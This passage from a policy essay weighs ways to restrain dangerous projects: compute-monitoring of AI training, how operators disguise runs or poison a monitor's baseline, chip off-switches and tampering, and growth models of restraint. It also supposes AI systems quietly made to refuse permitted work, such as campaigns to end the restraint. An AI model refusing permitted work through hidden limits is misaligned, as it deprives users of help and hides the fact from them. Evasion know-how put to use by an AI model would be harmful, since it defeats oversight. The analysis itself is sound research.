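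A research ban requires someone to distinguish forbidden ideas from permitted ones. Under the treaty, governments would do this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would check medium-sized training runs against lists of approved methods. The treaty can allow more chip use partly because it places strict limits on AI research.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up some beneficial AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also lists slower benefits from AI as a drawback of a halt. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high. Someone who put the chance at one in a million might well reject the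 treaty.

Scher and colleagues chose to keep AI chips so that people could go on using existing AI, accepting some loss of robustness in exchange for precision. They acknowledge that a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips and could begin a banned run at once. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, such a government might need a decade or more to rebuild.

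### What a chip reveals about its work

The treaty depends on distinguishing training from ordinary use, preferably without reading anyone's data. When a model answers a question, the chip passes data through it in one direction, called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The chip then updates the parameters. During the update it spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw briefly dips. A meter can detect this dip without access to the model or its data.

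In April, Ansari cited classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it, but found no systematic test against people trying to hide their training. Three experiments have since attempted such a test.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training runs from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Its accuracy was about 98.2% across nine kinds of GPU. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training runs and retraining the classifier to detect them. On kinds of disguise absent from its training data, the classifier's accuracy averaged 92%, but it caught only about 43% of runs that used the hardest kind.

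More than half of the test runs were training, so most flags were correct. Suppose that only 100 of every 100,000 jobs in a data center are hidden training. At the measured rates, the classifier would flag 99 of them and about 3,060 other jobs, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. If all 100 used the disguise that was hardest to detect, just over 1% would be correct. A regulator can raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more hidden training.

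The chip's owner controls the software that reports these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe, which an inspector could own and control, around a GPU's power cable. From five seconds of current readings, they could tell training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of runs for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule, which looks for the dip during updates, raised that to at least 98%. They added the rule to deal with a disguise they had already studied, so it may work less well on a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

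In Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the operator declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does only that work. A monitor then flags any later current that looks different from that recording. To hide training, an operator has to make it resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

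That rate seems low for one chip, but in a facility with 10,000 it would mean about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be much lower or several times higher. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised them together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. Kimpson had only one chip, so could not test this approach.

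The recording also gives operators a new way to cheat. If an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm that would reveal the fault. A recording that leaves out some of the permitted work is easier to notice, because the monitor raises constant alarms.

A meter on the whole building would be simpler than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a fluctuation in the power supply that repeats roughly once a second, when many chips pause together to exchange results. It relies on simulated data, so its false-alarm rate holds only for facilities that resemble the simulation. Equipment that evens out a data center's power demand can hide the fluctuation. Operators may install such equipment to help the grid, and Texas might require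 it.

None of these meters can detect what a computation is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a model answering questions about sports will look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. A chip simulating a telescope's frame would presumably look much like one simulating a probe's frame. The method may work for restricting a type of computation, such as training large models, but it cannot enforce a ban on settling other stars.

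### Chips that stop themselves

A monitor can only raise an alarm, and someone then has to stop the run. Some engineers have proposed chips that stop on their own. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small security blocks each control an essential circuit. Each block shuts off its circuit when its usage allowance runs out, unless a regulator renews the allowance with a digitally signed license. With 10,000 blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each, the system would occupy about half a percent of an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the blocks against physical attack would require making them larger.

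A chip that needs a license to run stops if the regulator withholds the license or makes no decision. This is an advantage over a monitor, though an owner who deceives the regulator still gets a license. Over centuries the same feature becomes a danger, because if the licensing body collapsed or lost its keys, hospitals and observatories that used these chips would lose them all at once.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments can already inspect data centers, meter their power and collect cloud companies' records. Tracking a chip's location should soon be feasible, and running such a system for several years might cost less than $1 million. The delay in a chip's replies to servers at known places limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. On-chip counters of operations and off-switches still need research. Estimates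 suggest that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread.

The security these devices need depends on the opponent. Companies that want to avoid a license fee would mostly attack the software, and existing protections can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could use commercial equipment to extract secret keys or disrupt the license check. States can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much. They are more likely to tamper with the design or the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari recommends devices that reveal tampering, an approach nuclear inspectors also use, because nobody can make a device that resists every attack.

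Countries that import chips may not accept off-switches that let a foreign government shut down their computers. Several governments could share the keys, but nobody has built such a system. The scheme also depends on a few factories making all the advanced chips. If other countries learn to make them without the security blocks, the off-switches will affect only people who buy the official chips.

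### Review before launch or delivery

A rocket company or a DNA manufacturer can examine each order before filling it. Its reviewers can use much richer evidence than a power meter provides.

Before the United States licenses a commercial rocket launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks about the payload's size, mass, owner, hazardous materials, orbit and intended operations. It consults other agencies about safety, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations, and leaves radio licenses to the Federal Communications Commission. An inspector can weigh a spacecraft and examine its engines, but must rely on the owner's statements for much of what it will do after launch. In 2016 the FAA approved a private mission to the Moon by Moon Express, relying partly on extra information the company had volunteered.

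The best-known failure of American satellite licensing began in December 2017, when the FCC refused to license four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American startup, because they were about the size of a paperback book and might be too small to track. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit the next month anyway, and Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. Nobody had to deceive a reviewer, because the FCC's refusal could not stop the rocket. A probe could leave in the same way unless every launch site in the world enforced the same refusals.

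DNA manufacturers also combine automatic screening with human judgment. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), the customer submits a genetic sequence and some information about themselves. Software compares the sequence with lists of genes from pathogens and toxins, and staff review any order it flags. The company may also ask the customer to attest to the intended use. A customer's false explanation doesn't affect the software's comparison, but the software can miss short fragments and AI-redesigned proteins.

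Outsiders can't easily learn how many honest orders this screening delays, because the companies hold the records. The protein classifier that Ali and colleagues tested gives a rough idea. It flagged about 8% of harmless proteins when set to catch nearly all toxins. If one order in 100,000 were dangerous, staff using such a tool would review about 8,000 honest orders for each dangerous one. Most of those customers would still get their DNA, days late, so the false positives would do much less harm than refusals. An AI system could review the flagged orders faster, but it would have to weigh the customer's explanation, and AI judgment is easiest to deceive at that step.

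The physical stop holds until a reviewer approves the order. If the approval is a mistake, the DNA may be as hard to recover as a probe. A correct refusal works only if no other supplier will fill the order.

### Combining AI judgment with a narrow physical limit

Supporters of compute thresholds already treat them as one layer among several. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger" for closer scrutiny, and Transformer would leave the final decision to tests of the model. A civilization could restrain starships similarly. AI systems would judge most projects, and the physical limit would apply only to a small class of projects that need very large amounts of the controlled input, such as heavy craft leaving the solar system.

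The invented figures from the break-even example show what this could gain. Out of a million projects, ten are forbidden. AI systems miss 5% of the forbidden projects and wrongly stop one legitimate project in 1,000, while a physical control misses 1% of the forbidden projects it covers. Suppose nine of the ten forbidden projects and 2% of the legitimate ones are large enough for the limit to apply.

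| Arrangement | Forbidden projects let through | Legitimate projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI judgment alone | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Physical ban on all projects | 0.10 | 999,990 |
| AI judgment, with a ban on large projects | 0.14 | 21,000 |
| The same, once builders make most forbidden projects small | 0.42 | 21,000 |
| AI judgment, with inspection of large projects | 0.32 | 3,000 |

Adding a ban on only the large projects to AI judgment provides 90% of the benefit of adding a total ban, with about 2% of the extra loss. It becomes worthwhile once a forbidden project does about 55,000 times as much harm as stopping a legitimate one, compared with 2.5 million times for a total ban. Extending the ban from large projects to all projects would be justified only if the ratio reached about 24 million.

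The narrow limit, a ban on large projects, is most valuable when the AI systems fail completely. If builders found a universal jailbreak, all ten forbidden projects would get through under AI judgment alone, but only about one would get through with the ban in place.

These results depend on forbidden projects staying large. The fourth row shows the case where builders learn to keep eight of the ten under the limit, for example by assembling a probe from many small launches. The ban then stops as many legitimate projects as before but prevents much less.

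Inspection could save most of the large legitimate projects. The last row assumes that inspectors clear nine in ten of them and that 2% of the large forbidden projects deceive the inspectors. That saves about 18,000 legitimate projects, but lets through more than twice as many forbidden ones as a ban on the large class would. Whether inspectors could be deceived that rarely is unknown. They would have a better chance if they opened the spacecraft and measured its engines and fuel instead of relying on the application. They should also not rely on the AI model that judged the project earlier.

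### What designs on paper leave open

Designers have tested the chip monitors only against evasion methods they devised themselves. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise after seeing how the detector responds, and the AI model in the tests had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gargiulo and Kulp also used a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari tested far more hardware and did let the evader respond to the detector, but Rahman works at MIRI, whose treaty depends on such a detector working. All three teams have published data or code, so others can try to defeat the monitors.

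These designs also assume that somebody acts on an alarm. Inspectors who get a thousand false alarms an hour may stop checking them, and a government may prefer to overlook a violation by an ally. Swarm's satellites reached orbit a month after a regulator had refused permission for them.

It is harder still to predict which honest people would give up their projects, as some exporters did under the American satellite rules. A biologist who needed 2 × 10^22 operations to train a model would have to apply for approval under MIRI's treaty. The biologist might train a smaller, less accurate model to avoid the paperwork, and no inspector would record that the treaty had stopped the larger project.

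## Economic models: what a long blanket restriction costs

Unrecorded losses like the biologist's smaller model matter more the longer a restriction lasts, because missing one discovery also means missing the later work that would have built on it. Economists model this kind of loss as slower growth.

Suppose an economy would grow by 3% a year with no restraint, 2% under a blanket control and 2.95% under a selective restraint. After a century, output under the blanket control would be (1.02/1.03)^100, or about 38%, of what it would have been with no restraint. Under the selective restraint, it would be about 95%. These growth rates are illustrative. The measured losses in satellites and pathogen research come from single fields and don't translate into a growth rate for a whole economy.

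The gap widens like this only if the control slows growth every year. If it made the economy 10% smaller once and did not change the growth rate, the loss would stay at 10%. A launch ban might have that effect, since most industries could carry on without new satellites. A cap on computing is more likely to slow growth every year, because researchers in many fields use computers to make discoveries.

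Growth of 3% also can't continue through a long reflection, since after a thousand years output would be about 7 trillion times today's. Suppose instead that growth stops when output reaches 1,000 times today's level. That takes 234 years at 3%, 238 years at 2.95% under the selective restraint, and 349 years at 2% under the blanket control. The selective restraint delays reaching that level by four years and the blanket control by 115, but people end up equally rich in every case. Whether the extra 111 years of delay matter depends on whose interests count.

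### If future people count fully

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion human lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay still wastes only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would waste entirely. One percent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom concluded that, for someone who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

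At that rate, a thousand-year reflection is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a million. If the blanket control delayed space settlement by its extra 111 years, it would need to lower the risk by only about one in nine million more than the selective restraint does. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument should therefore choose whichever restraint leaves the lower risk of catastrophe, and almost ignore growth unless it affects that risk.

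The same calculation is a poor guide to how people should live in the meantime. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, about 125 billion people will live during a thousand-year reflection. By Bostrom's lowest estimate, an eightieth of a second of delay prevents that many lives. Whether those people have telescopes and medicine hardly changes the total, so a planner who used only this calculation could impose great hardship on them for a tiny gain in safety.

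### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026) reached a very different answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he counted only existing people. He considers an AI far more capable than humans that might cure aging or might kill everyone. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. If it is launched and doesn't kill everyone, their yearly risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now would raise life expectancy if (1 − x)·1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below about 97%.

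Few people would take such a gamble, and Bostrom goes on to let society wait while research makes the launch safer. In the simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, society would wait about nine years. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives. The wait is often longer in these versions, but rarely very long.

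On this view a thousand-year reflection looks terrible, since everyone now alive would die during it. That changes if medicine improves in the meantime. If doctors cut the death rate by 90% before the launch, so that m₀ is 1/400, the threshold falls from 19% to about 1.7% and the best wait rises from nine years to 32. With a 3% yearly discount on future benefits, however, Bostrom finds that even a huge drop in mortality lengthens the wait only modestly. A selective restraint that spares medical research therefore makes waiting more attractive to the people who have to wait, while a blanket cap on computing that holds medicine back gives them a reason to want the restraint lifted, even at high risk.

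Bostrom also compares a fixed delay with a policy that depends on safety tests. The test-based policy does better because society launches early when the tests go well and waits longer when they go badly. A restraint applied project by project could similarly be lifted once evidence showed a project was safe, whereas a quota on chips applies regardless of the evidence about a particular project. But Bostrom doubts that regulators could specify the criteria precisely enough, and tests help only if decision-makers act on the results.

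In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom regards Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered. According to a note at the start of the paper, he had planned a companion analysis that also counted future people, but set it aside because the text was already long.

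### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

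In Jones's first model, consumption grows by 10% a year while people use AI, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes consumption 55 times higher but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%.

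His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. With γ at 2, society should accept at most a 4.9% risk to raise growth from 2% to 10%, and at most a 7.1% risk even if consumption became infinite. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer life does not run into the ceiling on well-being that limits the gains from extra consumption.

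The same model also gives the extinction risk that a restraint must remove to be worthwhile. With γ at 2 and Jones's other inputs, welfare is proportional to 7/r − 1/(r + g), where g is growth and r is 2%, the sum of a 1% death rate and a 1% discount on the future. This expression equals 330 at 3% growth and 325 at 2% growth. Slowing growth from 3% to 2% is therefore worthwhile if it removes an extinction risk of more than 1 − 325/330, or about 1.5%. The table shows this break-even risk for each restraint in the growth example, and for a blanket control that also stops the death rate from halving.

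| What the restraint costs | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls from 3% to 2.95% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Growth falls from 3% to 2% | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Growth falls from 3% to 2%, and death rates do not halve | 34% | 27% |

When γ is 2, losing medical advances matters far more than losing economic growth. A blanket control would do a rich society fairly little harm if all it gave up was more consumer goods. The strongest economic case for selective restraint is that it would let laboratory research continue. A selective restraint that blocked most biology, as Fable 5's safeguards did at launch, would lose much of that advantage.

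In Jones's model, giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether medicine improves. Jones cuts the discount rate so that the distant future counts for much more, keeps γ at 2, and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. If death rates stay the same, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. If death rates halve, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, which makes the population grow permanently faster when people live longer. In a simpler example without this population effect, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

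In the table's calculation, a restraint lasting a thousand years costs almost as much as a permanent one. At a 2% discount rate, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about two billionths of the same benefit today, so a promise that the restraint will eventually end is worth almost nothing at that rate. Someone who doesn't discount the future can treat even a very long restraint as a small part of history, provided that it ends.

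### When slower growth raises the risk

Jones's models treat a society that does without the dangerous technology as safe from extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. If some dangerous technology already exists, stopping growth leaves people exposed to it every year. The paper finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, slowing down reduces both consumption and safety.

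Part of the reason is exposure time. Suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and that people eventually reach a level where they are safe. If a blanket control slows technological growth from 3% a year to 2%, technology takes 35 years to double instead of about 23, so people spend about 49% longer at each dangerous level. If the total chance of catastrophe was 10% at 3% growth, it would rise to 14.5%. Selective restraint that slows growth only to 2.95% would raise it to 10.2%. To break even, the blanket control would have to cut the yearly risk by a third, and the selective restraint by less than 2%.

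The other reason is that people will give up more for safety as they get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for the yearly risk as a constant multiplied by C^ε·x^β, where C is consumption and x is the share of output that society keeps rather than gives up for safety. If ε is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling C doubles the risk, but cutting x from 1 to 0.71 cancels the increase. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so they become willing to cut x further, and the risk eventually falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

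Aschenbrenner warned in an early version of the work that even short-term stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future. He also acknowledged that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, society may be unable to avoid catastrophe at any speed. The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner allows two main exceptions to the case for speed: extreme policy failures and risks caused directly by acceleration.

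Critics have focused on these exceptions. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that growing richer does not remove this fear. Another, on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspects that the argument fails if the most dangerous period is dangerous enough. Suppose a society would face a 0.01% yearly risk of catastrophe if it did not advance, and a 5% yearly risk for 50 years if it did. Its chance of catastrophe would be 9.5% over a thousand years if it did not advance, but 92% over 50 years if it did.

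A long reflection would face these problems in a milder form, because humanity would already be reasonably safe and a world that can enforce a shared ban has presumably reduced the rivalry between states. But if the remaining risk were one in a million a year and further progress would have removed it, 115 more years of exposure would add about one chance in 9,000 of catastrophe. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, that added risk is about a thousand times worse than the delay itself. A person who gives future people full weight therefore has a strong reason to care about growth, as far as it brings better vaccines, asteroid defenses or safer reactors.

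Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, so it counts against blanket controls much more than selective ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly distinguishes slowing science from directing effort toward other goals, and suggests that favoring safer technologies for several years could be quite valuable. A restraint that blocked dangerous projects but let protective research continue would aim to do this. Its weakness is in fields such as virology, where research can be both dangerous and protective, and the AI judges' false positives would block work that keeps people safe.

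### Hanson's objection and the replies

Hanson thinks any long reflection would bring stagnation, however its designers meant to enforce it. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he observes that small choices made by many people at once add up within decades to changes that society could reverse only at enormous cost. Stopping all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does, and he says that coordination would deserve the name "world government." People would grow used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the regime might last forever.

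Bostrom lists several of the same dangers among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong. The apparatus enforcing the pause could push the world toward totalitarianism, and a recession could make people fight over what they have. A pause could also become permanent because each generation finds its own reasons to extend it, especially if one international body has wide discretion over its timing.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people might reason worse about morality in a static economy. Without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people have more reason to make self-serving moral arguments. Engineering and commerce also reward people for understanding the world correctly, and a society with less of both might lose the habit. The essay concedes that advocates of a long reflection may not intend to stop growth, though a ban on settling space would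 eventually limit resources.

Defenders answer that Hanson attacks a much broader ban than they want. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* would permit changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that reversal is always a matter of cost, and that perhaps only total extinction is truly irreversible. The probe fits the defenders' narrower category fairly well, since nobody could recall it. Many social changes fit less clearly, and forbidding them too would bring back Hanson's problem.

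Ord's preferred arrangement is also much looser than a world government. Hanson quotes Ord's guess that humanity could best secure itself with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints." *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* summarizes his more recent view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible to both. Such an agreement might hold for decades, but Hanson's objection is more persuasive over centuries, because new powers that had never signed it would arise.

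Other defenders accept that the reflection might be unpleasant or even permanent, but think alternatives such as extinction or a future that has lost everything people now value are worse. Hanson apparently disagrees, and would rather have an unrestrained future of digital minds than an eternal reflection. These defenders also note that most of human history was nearly static, so people may tolerate slow change better than Hanson expects.

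One skeptical commenter doubts that anyone could fund Alzheimer's research and then forbid treatments that prolong life past 120, because people want those treatments for themselves. The commenter thinks a society could more easily delay a technology that costs a great deal and benefits no one in particular, which describes a starship. Hanson likewise allows that society might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times." Forbidding a short list of projects for a thousand years would satisfy the limit on areas but not the limit on time.

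### Who would control the list

Selective restraint addresses Hanson's worry about stagnation much better than his worry about power. With growth at 2.95% and the laboratories open, the world would not be static. But for refusal to work, every capable AI system on Earth would have to refuse the same projects. This would require what amounts to a world authority to decide which projects are refused, check how each developer trains its systems, and stop anyone from building a system that doesn't refuse them.

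The power of selective refusal would be harder to see than control of launch sites, because everyone notices when rockets stop flying. If the people who train AI systems quietly added an item to the list of refused tasks, such as campaigning to end the reflection, campaigners might notice only that their AI systems had become less helpful. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development are a small example of what a developer can do.

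An authority over launch would make far fewer kinds of decision and have little influence over what people write or study, whereas an authority over all advanced chips would have much more. The growth models leave out this advantage of some blunt controls. A civilization could make selective restraint less dangerous by publishing the list, letting rival institutions train and inspect the systems, and making the ban lapse on a set date unless people renew it. An expiry date would stop a small group from prolonging the reflection by blocking its end, but probe builders could wait for that date and would need only one failure to renew.

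### What the models leave out

The numbers in these models are mostly assumptions. Jones describes his yearly extinction risks as completely made up. When he raises the risk from 1% to 2% with γ at 1, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 40 years to zero. Mistakes can also change the results. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to temporary pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had hidden cases where pausing was best.

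Jones also assumes that one planner decides for everyone, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if." He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. In both his model and Bostrom's, society decides when or how long to use a technology, and nobody evades that decision by launching it secretly. The break-even risks in the table therefore apply only to a restriction that works.

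Nor does either of them estimate how much a particular control would slow growth. For a cap on computing, an economist would need to know how much future growth depends on the largest computations, to what extent better software could replace chips, and how many researchers would give up their projects rather than apply for permission. Existing export controls offer some evidence because economists can compare restricted firms with similar unrestricted ones. A worldwide control would leave no unrestricted economy for comparison, so even after a century of 2% growth, people might be unable to tell whether growth would have been faster without it.
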